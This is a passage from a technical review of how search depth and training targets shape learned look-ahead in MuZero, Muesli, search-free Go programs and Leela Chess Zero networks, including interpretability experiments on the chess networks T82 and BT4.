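He and colleagues then measured the model's error on every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 in the other two games. The error was larger for sequences the behaviour policy was less likely to choose. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies, so planning with an early model might not reveal that those policies are better.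 The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because of the shorter horizon.

To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues ran MCTS with the learned model and with the true one. They replaced the value network with random rollouts, so any benefit had to come from the model. They also compared the usual prior with a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability.

With the uniform prior, search in the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though far less well than search in the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy network as the prior, a long enough search beat the raw policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search in the true model did. In Breakout it never beat the raw policy. A test in Cart Pole showed that the policy prior kept the search closer to actions for which the model's predictions were accurate.

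He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the network a better representation of values and policies, and less by supporting deep planning. However, their planning test was harder than normal play. When MuZero searched with its value network, it clearly outperformed its raw policy for most of training in these environments. Planning with the learned model also worked well in Go. In 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it matched planning with AlphaZero's perfect simulator, even in searches about 100 times as long as those in training.

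An inaccurate model would weaken the pressure to look ahead, and would weaken it most in the positions where looking ahead is most valuable. If the training games never include a knight sacrifice like the one in the puzzle, AlphaZero's search can still find the mate by applying the rules. MuZero's search has to predict the unfamiliar line with g, and if the prediction is wrong, the target will steer the policy away from the winning move, as the target from a very short search can.

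### What the hidden states contain

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examined the hidden states directly, using small agents trained on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The true state is the car's position and speed. MuZero's hidden states largely reproduced this two-dimensional space, although no part of the loss required it. However, they stretched the space so that states with very different values were far apart.

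They then compared two ways of reaching a hidden state for the same moment in a game, one applying h to the actual observation and the other applying g repeatedly from an earlier state. The two paths separated and ended in different regions. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify a possible cause in a much simpler setting, the control of linear systems. Rotating the hidden states can leave all the predicted costs unchanged, so a model that learns from costs one step ahead may use different coordinates before and after the step. They suggest predicting several steps ahead or aligning the coordinates explicitly.

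The model is still useful despite this mismatch. De Vries and colleagues let their agents observe the real state only occasionally and rely on g in between. All of the agents still solved Mountain Car when they observed the state every 10 steps. One agent, trained with an extra loss that pulled the two paths together, solved it with gaps of up to 200 steps.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from a hidden state. They tested it on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate after a few uses of g but blurry after 20. The Atari pictures were worse, and in Breakout the ball was missing even before the first use of g. The decoder's loss also shaped the hidden states, so an ordinary MuZero might store less of the board,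 although adding the decoder didn't change playing strength much overall.

Guei and colleagues also decoded the states inside a Gomoku search tree into pictures. These became blurry when the search placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after a win. The predicted values were more reliable, staying accurate for about 10 steps past the end of the game. MCTS averages the errors along a line of play, and in Go they partly cancelled out. Longer searches therefore still improved play in both board games, but scores in Breakout and Ms Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

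These pictures show that g can predict how the board changes when it is given the moves, but not whether h works out future moves by itself. Testing that would require decoding the later moves of a line from s⁰, before g has received any actions, and then altering that information to see whether the raw policy changes its choice. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) made similar alterations to the hidden states of IRIS and DIAMOND, two learned models that simulate Atari games. Linear probes could read the positions of objects from these states, and shifting the states along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions to match.

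## How much search the targets need

MuZero uses search to compute the policy network's targets, to choose moves in the training games, and to choose moves when the finished program plays. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switched these uses on and off separately to measure what each contributes. Their experiments and several later programs show how strong a policy network can become, playing without search, when its targets come from a search that looks only a step or two ahead.

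### Targets, training games and final play

The experiments covered eight tasks. Three were simulated control problems: Acrobot (swinging a double pendulum upright), Cheetah (running) and Humanoid (standing up). The others were the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, a toy maze game called Minipacman, 9×9 Go, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Full MuZero ran 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other tasks.

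Hamrick and colleagues compared it with four variants that play with the raw policy in the final tests:

- One-step: the targets come from a tree one step deep, and the raw policy also chooses the training moves.
- Targets only: a full search computes the targets, but the raw policy chooses the training moves.
- Data only: a full search chooses the training moves, but the targets come from a one-step tree.
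- Targets and data: a full search does both.

On a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is full MuZero, the median scores were 46.7 for one-step, 68.5 for targets only, 66.7 for data only, and 90.3 for targets and data. The table gives rounded scores by task, ordered by the difference between the last two columns.

| Task | Targets only | Data only | Targets and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 |
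| Ms. Pacman | 46 | 58 | 93 |
| 9×9 Go | 49 | 35 | 56 |
| Cheetah | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Acrobot | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| Humanoid | 77 | 86 | 88 |
| Minipacman | 68 | 105 | 97 |
| Hero | 92 | 109 | 100 |

The last two columns give the cleanest test of the targets, because those variants differ only in how deeply they search to produce the targets. The one-step variant also trains its model to predict one step instead of five, which could weaken it for other reasons. Deeper targets added 88 points in Sokoban, 35 in Ms. Pacman and 21 in Go, but reduced performance in Hero and Minipacman. In Sokoban, the data-only network solved no puzzles, even though a full search had chosen its training moves. With full-search targets, the raw policy solved 85% of the puzzles, compared with 97% for full MuZero.

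Searching in the final games made a large difference only in Acrobot and Go. In Go, the raw policy of the targets-and-data variant won 40% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level MCTS program, while full MuZero won 72%.

### Limiting the depth of the tree

Hamrick and colleagues then limited the search during training to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, with the same number of simulations, and tested the raw policies. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, trees two steps deep were enough for reasonable performance.

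Deeper trees still helped in some tasks. The rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96 in Go, 0.59 in Sokoban, 0.55 in Acrobot and 0.52 in Ms. Pacman. In Minipacman it was −0.88, so deeper trees made the policy worse. A rank correlation measures how consistently the score rises or falls with depth, not by how much. In Go, deeper trees almost always gave a better policy, but going from two plies to unlimited depth improved it only modestly, so two plies was still a workable choice.

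The number of simulations mattered more consistently than search depth. More simulations helped in all tasks up to a point, but too many hurt performance in several. A wide, shallow search can still compare many moves and replies, so limiting depth removes only part of the benefit of search.

Ota and colleagues varied the number of simulations in AlphaZero while keeping total computation fixed. The table gives the resulting win rates on 9×9 Go against a fixed opponent after 800 million and 4,800 million simulator evaluations.

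| Simulations per move | 800 million | 4,800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 18% |
| 4 | 61% | 85% |
| 8 | 69% | 86% |
| 16 | 57% | 89% |
| 32 | 34% | 83% |
| 64 | 15% | 72% |

A search with four simulations can look at most four plies ahead, yet it trained a better policy than a search with 64. The 64-simulation version played only about a sixteenth as many moves, so its targets may have been better individually but too few. Its win rate was still rising when training ended. Using visit counts as the target probably caused the failure with two simulations, since Gumbel MuZero learned the same game with two.

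The searches can't be too short, since very short ones mostly repeat the prior. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a program that raised its search from 300 to 800 visits per move during training. Its final network was rated 1,658 as a raw policy, about 2,456 with 100 simulations and about 2,925 with 1,000. The raw policy was therefore far weaker than the searches it had learned from. Targets from deeper searches would probably not have helped it much, since it was already failing to learn most of what the existing ones contained.

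### Value errors in rarely visited positions

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MCTS with breadth-first search in agents that had finished training. Breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before it goes deeper. Their version ignored the policy network and chose the action with the highest value. Performance fell sharply with any amount of search, even when the search used the true rules instead of the learned model. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to evaluate the position after each one. Choosing the action with the highest value after those five simulations was much worse than playing the raw policy.

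Since the search uses the true rules, the fault must lie in the value network. The network learns from positions in the training games, where the policy rarely makes bad moves, so it sees few of the positions that follow them. Its estimates for those positions can be far off, and a search that takes the maximum will select the overestimates. Suppose there are five moves. The right one leads to a position worth 0.9, which the network values correctly. The other four lead to positions worth 0.5, and the network's estimate for each is independently too high or too low by 0.5, with equal probability. At least one wrong move will then look better than the right one in 15 cases out of 16.

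MCTS mostly avoids this problem because the prior steers it away from moves to which the policy assigns low probability. The policy network must therefore contain information about bad moves that the value network lacks. In these agents, the raw policy is unlikely to choose moves by representing the position after every action and rating it as the value network does, because it should then make the same mistakes as the breadth-first search. It could still look ahead along the few lines to which it assigns high probability.

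### Programs that look only one step ahead

Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, kept a learned model like MuZero's but removed the tree. Their program applies the model once to each action it considers, and adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the next state to get a Q-value. The policy's target is

π′(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(clip(A(a), −1, 1))

where A(a) is the action's advantage, scaled by the typical size of advantages. The clipping keeps A(a) between −1 and 1, so one target can change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. The loss also contains a term like REINFORCE's, computed from the rewards in recorded games.

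Muesli plays with the raw policy, without search. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 1,041% of the human level. The latest version of MuZero, which had a very similar network but searched in both training and play, scored 1,047%. The standard error was 40 percentage points for each. With smaller networks, Muesli beat a version that used MCTS, and limiting its search depth improved the MCTS version. Hessel and colleagues suggest that a small model may not be accurate enough for deep search.

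On 9×9 Go, Muesli's raw policy won about 75% of its games against Pachi, less than a MuZero-style program with 150 simulations per move. Adding MCTS to Muesli in the test games closed part of the gap, so the rest may come from deeper search during training.

Approximate value iteration, the method that Boige and colleagues tested in Hex, removes the policy network as well. Written as a formula, its one-ply target for the value of a position s is

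y(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) − γV(s′) ]

where R is the reward, s′ is the position after the move, and γ discounts later results. Besides 7×7 Hex, they used Connect Four and artificial game trees with known values.

In both board games, the value network trained without a tree was more accurate than AlphaZero's at every search budget tested, and all 20 training runs were stable. In Connect Four, the program used at most 7 network evaluations per move and lost narrowly to AlphaZero with 512 simulations, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. Search-based programs beat it in Othello and 9×9 Go, but they improved when its value network replaced their own. A value network can evidently learn foresight without deep tree search during training. These results don't directly apply to raw policies, because the program still looks one ply ahead when it plays.

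Like the breadth-first search, this program picks the move with the highest value one step ahead, yet it plays well. Its training games probably explain the difference. It made 30% of its training moves at random in Connect Four and Hex, and otherwise played the move its value network rated highest. Overrated moves therefore soon appeared in the data, where training could correct their values.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a single network trained to predict the Q-value of every move in full-size Go, with no search in training or play. After five months on seven graphics processors, it reached 5 dan on an online Go platform, which the paper equates to a rating of 2,000 to 2,100. AlphaGo Zero's raw policy had a rating of 3,055, but its network was about twice as deep and learned with far more computation. The comparison is rough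 because the ratings come from different groups of opponents and Liu and Wang's network was still improving.

### How depth accumulates over training

If policies trained on shallow search targets are about as strong as those trained on deep ones, then most of their foresight does not come from deep trees. The evidence for this is good on Atari but weaker in Go and Sokoban, where deeper search still helped. Training on shallow targets might therefore seem unlikely to teach a network to look far ahead.

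However, a shallow search can have a deep target, because the values at the end of its short lines come from earlier training. Bootstrapping means updating an estimate from other, later estimates, and repeating it carries results back from the end of the game. In the chess puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it and White mates. Suppose that a program starts by judging the positions after the sacrifice by material alone, and updates every value by looking one ply ahead. From White's point of view, the values change like this:

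| | Before the sacrifice | After the sacrifice | After the capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Update 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Update 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Update 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By the third update, a one-ply search from the first position gives the knight move a value of 1, so the policy target will favour it. With a three-ply search, the target would have favoured it at the first update, but the final target is the same.

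In theory, then, deeper search mainly makes learning faster. *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that each iteration of *policy iteration* with an h-step search multiplies the error in the values by at most γ^h. If γ is 0.99, reducing the error to a hundredth takes up to 459 iterations with one-step search and 46 with ten-step search. However, each iteration takes more computation with deeper search, as *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) notes. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that if a program chooses moves with a deep search but bootstraps its values in the usual way, the error may not shrink at every step. Using the best values found inside the tree solves this.

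These results assume exact values for every position, but a network loses some information each time it learns from its own estimates. If each round of training preserved 90% of a difference in value, a difference ten plies away would shrink to 35% of its original size over the ten rounds needed with one-ply searches, and to 81% over the two rounds needed with five-ply searches.

Most programs reduce this loss by also learning from what happened later in the game. In the Go experiments of Hamrick and colleagues, a result 50 moves away still made up about 60% of the value target. Several experiments show that this helps. Muesli became much weaker when one-step values replaced the longer returns in its policy update. The search-free method of Ota and colleagues did worse in Go and Hex with one-step value targets, though it also did worse with final results alone. When Liu and Wang started training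 with one-step updates, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values in all three attempts. All three attempts that began by learning from game results succeeded. But the runs of Boige and colleagues show that one-step updates can work by themselves, at least in games of moderate size.

The bootstrapping reply is therefore right that shallow search need not produce shallow targets. A policy network trained on one-ply searches may still have to predict the consequences of events many plies away. This could even make look-ahead easier to learn, because the network would need to look only one ply further at a time. But as with the two-simulation Gumbel searches, those consequences affect the target only through the value network, so the policy network gains nothing by distinguishing sacrifices that the value network scores the same.

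Bootstrapping also depends on which positions the program visits. If White never plays the sacrifice in training, the program never updates the values of the positions that follow it and can only generalise from similar ones. A deep search with the correct rules doesn't need this experience, so it should add most to the targets for moves that look bad but work for an unusual tactical reason, which are also the moves that heuristics are most likely to get wrong.

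## Leela Chess Zero: what a network trained on visit counts computes

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that trains its policy and value heads by the AlphaZero method, with visit distributions as the policy target. Several researchers have looked inside Leela's networks to find out how the networks choose a move in a single forward pass.

Most of this work concerns one network, T82. Jenner and colleagues note that T82 trained on the stored results of searches run by an earlier Leela network, rather than on its own searches. This makes it a clear case of result imitation.

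T82 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It keeps a separate list of numbers (activations) for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each piece of text. It has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. In each layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes every square separately. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, which set how much information it copies from one square to another.

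The policy head scores a move using only the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that T82 might also store future moves on the squares they involve.

### Evidence for the third move

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

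- A much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10%.
- T82 gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply was more or less forced.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. (Two later papers that reuse the method give the thresholds for the small network as 5% and 70%.) The selection favours positions where simple heuristics fail and T82 succeeds, so the results do not describe T82's play in general. It also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% of the original puzzles.

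The main experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made an altered version with one small change, such as an extra pawn or a piece on a different square. They chose changes that made T82 reject the winning move but hardly affected the small network. They then ran T82 on the original puzzle and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the winning move became less probable, the original activations contained information that the output depended on.

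They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's target square mattered most in late layers. In the layers between, the third move's target square became important, although no piece would land there for another two plies. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, that square is h4, where the rook gives mate. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

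Attention head 12 in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting the single attention entry that connects these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The large effects occur in a minority of puzzles, so this head can't be the whole mechanism.

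Other heads follow the way one type of piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, which should hide what the rook could do from there. In longer puzzles, blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

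Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move's target square from the activations. Given the target square t of the first move, the probe assigns each square y a probability proportional to

exp[ (U h_y) · (V h_t) ]

where h_y and h_t are the activations of the two squares, and U and V are learned matrices. The probe was right in 92% of puzzles after layer 12. On a copy of T82 with random weights, the same kind of probe reached only 15%, so training must have produced most of the information that it reads.

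A probe can show that information is present, and the interventions show that T82 uses it. Together, these results meet the definition of internal look-ahead. The evidence is strongest for sacrifices that the opponent captures. When the first two moves landed on different squares, the effects were generally weaker, and the special attention entry mattered less than the rest of its head.

### Longer lines and competing moves

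Cruz extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which come four and six plies after the first. The effect of a future move depended on which moves in the line shared a target square. The fifth move's square mattered if the opponent had just captured a piece on the third move's square and the fifth move went elsewhere, but hardly mattered if the fifth move recaptured on the square the opponent had just moved to.

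The ordering was the same for the third move, and the same attention head was involved at both distances. T82 therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at different points in a line, which is more general than a separate rule for each distance. But head 12 of layer 12 matters most in lines that lead to mate, while head 17 of the same layer matters most in other lines.

The seventh move appears to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its square had a small effect, and a probe could predict it only slightly better from T82 than from a random network. Patching also showed no significant direct role for the opponent's moves when they had their own target squares, although probes could predict those moves from the activations.

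To test whether T82 considers more than one line, Cruz searched over four million puzzles for positions where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each move led to a nearly forced continuation. Only 609 qualified. Corrupting the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. We would expect this if T82 compared the two continuations, but the effects were modest and each group had only 36 to 111 puzzles.

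Cruz cautions that these experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might learn that a sacrifice on one square often goes with a mate on another, and mark both squares without working out the position in between. Such a network would still represent and use a future move, but it might fail in unfamiliar positions where step-by-step calculation would succeed.

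Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated each attention and feed-forward step with a layer that uses only a few of its many units at a time. Many of these units, called features, respond to something recognisable, such as an enemy knight or a square where the queen could give check. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, the researchers picked the 100 features that most influenced that move.

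The two sets shared only 7.05% of their combined features, or about 13 of every 100 features in each set. The overlap was 1.63% when one move was clearly ahead and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. When one move was clearly ahead, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but later features for the other move by only 1.8%.

Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. They note that their results match the design of the policy head, which scores each move from its own pair of squares, so some separation is to be expected. Computing each move separately also differs from search, which compares where the moves lead. These figures count all influential features, including simple ones that detect pieces, so they don't measure how much of the computation concerns future positions.

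One position in Lin and colleagues' study shows how the computation can go wrong. White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raises the queen move to 91.7%. Switching off a single feature that detects this pawn has nearly the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 gives too much weight to defence in this position.

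### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann and colleagues found the same kind of failure in thousands of puzzles. They used a technique called the logit lens to read T82's policy after every layer, switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing the activations to the policy head. Playing strength rose from 351 Elo at the input to 993 after layer 5, increased only slightly to 1,117 by layer 11, and then climbed to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 at the final output. The readouts may understate the strength of the earlier layers, because the policy head was trained on the last layer's activations.

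The top move can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle, Black sacrifices a knight, White takes it with a pawn, and Black mates with a rook. The sacrifice first becomes the top move at layer 6, with a probability of 27%. At layers 9 and 10, the top move is a queen check that loses the queen. At layer 12, the rook move that mates later in the line has 52%, although it is too early to play. The sacrifice becomes the top move again at layer 13 and ends with 88%.

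In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranks first at some layer but another move ranks first in the final output. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 puzzles that T82 solved. They kept only puzzles where T82 gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the moves before it had been played, which excludes positions where T82 couldn't have followed up the first move.

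The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and its first move is usually a check or a capture. In 68.3% of cases, T82 plays a quiet move instead. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move is still ranked first after the last attention step and loses that rank only in the final feed-forward step.

The right move might sometimes rank first in one of the many layers by luck or through a simple heuristic, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests for look-ahead. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

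They also checked whether the intermediate solutions depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the right move ranked first at layer 13 and patching showed that the third move's square mattered. Cutting the special attention entry in layer 12 displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other entries. Also cutting the corresponding entry in a head of layer 13 raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control. These figures are lower bounds, since the same information can travel by other routes. Look-ahead was necessary for many of the intermediate solutions, but we can't tell whether the rest came from look-ahead or a lucky heuristic.

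### Steering against caution

The quiet replacements suggested that the late layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of a well-known chess engine. Each term gives a position a score for something like king safety or the opponent's threats. For a layer with policy π, the preference for a concept c is

Σ π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(present position)]

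where the sum runs over the legal moves m. This is the average change in the score if the layer chose the move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then tested whether this shift causes the mistakes. Over 10,000 positions from ordinary games, they calculated the average direction in which a change of activations would make T82 care more about reducing the opponent's threats. During puzzles, they pushed the activations of every square the opposite way after layer 13:

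h′ = h − 0.5 · n · v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and n is the average length of the activations in that layer.

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, T82 with the push solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before, which raised its solve rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not in the general set. Pushes in random directions had a much smaller effect.

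This is good causal evidence that a preference for safety suppresses many correct moves. But the push also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover solutions that T82 had already found. The push makes play more aggressive, which helps solve these puzzles. In 98.3% of the forgotten ones, the winning line starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

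Sandmann and colleagues examined whether their concepts merely stand in for checks and captures. Concepts that were better at picking out these moves tended to be more effective for steering. But three of the four safety-related concepts steered more effectively than this relationship would predict, so a general tendency to play checks and captures does not explain the whole effect.

### The training target in forgotten puzzles

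T82 was trained to match search results, not to solve puzzles. If the self-play search also missed the sacrifices, T82's quiet moves would be accurate imitation, and the error would be in its training targets. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings that had generated T82's training data. Each search stopped when further simulations barely changed the visit distribution, after a median of 861 visits.

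On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the right move. The right move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The next table compares this visit-count target with the policies read from layer 13 and from the final output.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Right move's share of visits (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Right move's probability, layer 13 (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
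| Right move's probability, final output (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Cross-entropy with the target, layer 13 | 1.72 nats | 1.03 nats |
| Cross-entropy with the target, final output | 2.22 nats | 0.52 nats |

In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the last layer moves the policy away from the target, giving it a higher loss than at layer 13. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed T82 towards the sacrifice, and Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network, rather than its objective, is responsible for the failure.

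The search succeeds where a single pass of T82 fails because it evaluates the position after the sacrifice separately. On average, the value head gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning from the starting position of a forgotten puzzle and a 75.6% chance after the right move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the right move above the one after T82's preferred move, so using external code to look one ply ahead and compare the two positions would correct nearly all these mistakes.

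The search also has to try the sacrifice despite its low prior. The self-play settings ensure this by treating every untried move at the root as a certain win. The target missed the right move in only 49 puzzles, mostly because the value head rated the position after that move as lost.

Short searches find fewer of the solutions in normal play, where the engine doesn't use this setting. With the final policy as the prior, the engine finds the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when limited to 8 positions, 92.0% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048. When it takes its prior from layer 13 instead, the figures are 75.3%, 94.8% and 99.3%. The override mostly increases the number of positions the engine must search to find the solution.

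### Rare positions and the average loss

Sandmann and colleagues note that these positions most likely never occurred in training. Their test shows what the target would have been, but a position that is absent from the data adds nothing to the average loss, so it does not train the network to look ahead.

The last layer's caution may even have lowered the average loss. The layer raises the loss by about 0.5 nats on forgotten puzzles and lowers it by about the same amount on solved ones. Because there are more solved puzzles, it lowers the average loss over both sets by about 0.23 nats. Part of this contrast follows from how the sets were chosen, since they differ in whether the final output is right. But the result shows how a network can do well on its objective while overriding correct look-ahead in a minority of positions.

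Suppose one in a thousand training positions resembled a forgotten puzzle, and T82 could reduce its loss on those positions from 2.22 nats to 0.52, the loss on solved puzzles. Its average loss would fall by only 0.0017 nats, and could easily rise if the change also made T82 slightly too aggressive in the other positions. The conclusion that the network is at fault, rather than its objective, therefore holds for the target in each position but not necessarily for the average loss that training minimises.

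T82 guided the searches in the test, but an earlier network guided the searches that produced T82's training data. Those earlier searches might have found fewer of the sacrifices, although the 93.1% leaves a wide margin.

An older study also suggests that the frequency of positions matters. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) tested earlier Leela networks on chess endgames with three to five pieces, for which tablebases list the perfect result of every position. The raw policy's accuracy depended less on the distance to a win or loss than on the number of positions at that distance. If the depth of internal look-ahead had been the main limit on accuracy, distance should have mattered more. However, the number of positions in a tablebase is only a rough guide to how often similar ones came up in training.

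Haque also compared the raw policy with the full search. The search corrected some of the policy's errors, but in other positions it replaced a correct move with a wrong one because the value head misjudged a whole branch of the tree. Training on the search results from those positions would teach the network to abandon the correct move. In the forgotten puzzles, by contrast, the target is reliable but the policy is unreliable.

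### Can visit counts take the credit?

T82 shows that a network can acquire internal look-ahead when it is trained on the results of searches but not their steps. But none of these studies examined a network with the same design, size and training positions and a different policy target, so they don't establish whether training on visit counts caused the look-ahead.

The look-ahead has other possible causes. The value loss may have contributed, as it may in AlphaZero. T82's input also includes, for each square, the other squares some piece could reach from it in one move, which could make lines of play easier to follow. Jenner and colleagues also point out that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. If so, a network might learn to look ahead from many training targets.

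The patching results don't measure the pressure to learn to look ahead either. If a network's target puts nearly all its weight on the right move, lowering that move's probability from 50% to 13% raises the loss by about 1.3 nats. This increase shows how much the trained T82 can depend on the third move's square in a selected puzzle. A network that had never learned to look ahead would have used the same capacity for better heuristics, so its loss would probably exceed T82's by less than this, especially when averaged over all training positions.

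A more direct test would be to train two networks of T82's design on the same positions, one on visit counts and the other on a target that involves no search. Researchers could then compare their losses and repeat the patching experiments on both. If the third move's square mattered equally in both networks, the look-ahead in T82 could not be attributed specifically to training on visit counts.

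## Chess networks trained on engine evaluations or game results

Two studies trained chess networks on targets other than visit counts. One trained networks from scratch on a conventional chess engine's evaluations. The other further trained a finished Leela network on games it played against itself without search. Neither tested for internal look-ahead, but both help to separate what visit counts teach a raw policy from what other targets can teach it.

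### Learning Stockfish's evaluations

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used Stockfish 16, the strongest engine of the time, to label positions from 10 million games people had played on Lichess. These labels also come from search, but they are values instead of visit counts. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and produced 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

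Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Ruoss and colleagues converted a score of x centipawns into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 · x))

A move that leaves the player a pawn down scores about 41%, and one that leaves the player nine pawns down, roughly a queen, scores 3.5%. MCTS would soon stop exploring both, leaving each with a visit share close to zero. A network trained on evaluations has to tell them apart, so it can lower its loss by working out the replies to bad moves as well as good ones. But every forced mate counts as 100%, however long it takes, so this target doesn't train the network to find the quickest one. In won positions, the program could switch between winning plans and fail to win. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all scored above 99%.

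They compared three targets:

- **Action value:** the network receives a position and a move, and predicts Stockfish's evaluation of that move. The program plays the legal move with the highest prediction.
- **State value:** the network receives only a position and predicts its evaluation. The program tries each legal move and plays the one that leaves the opponent worst off.
- **Best move:** the network predicts which move Stockfish rated highest, and the program plays the most probable one.

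Only the best-move network plays as a raw policy. The other two need a forward pass for each legal move (about 30 in a typical position), and external code compares the results. For the state-value network, that code also looks one ply ahead.

With small networks and a million games, the action-value program was 492 Elo stronger than the best-move program, and the state-value program was 257 Elo stronger. Much of the action-value lead came from having about 30 labels per position. When each network learned from 40 million examples, the action-value program led by 252 Elo and the state-value program by 264. Ruoss and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the best-move target does worse because it discards everything except the top move, and that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap.

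The way the programs choose moves probably also explains part of the gap. According to the Leela Chess Zero blog post *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), a Leela network typically performs about 150 Elo better on puzzles when it rates every move with its value head than when it uses its raw policy.

Longer searches did not make the labels more useful. A small network solved 83.3% of puzzles when Stockfish had half a second per move, and 84.0% when it had 50 milliseconds. The network's depth mattered more. With the number of parameters held roughly constant, puzzle accuracy was 55% with 2 layers, 80% with 8 and 81% with 16, and it fell slightly with 32. The benefit of depth would make sense if the network computes its evaluations in several steps, and looking ahead is one way to do that. But a 4-layer network solved only 41%, less than the 2-layer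 one, so training difficulties also affected these results.

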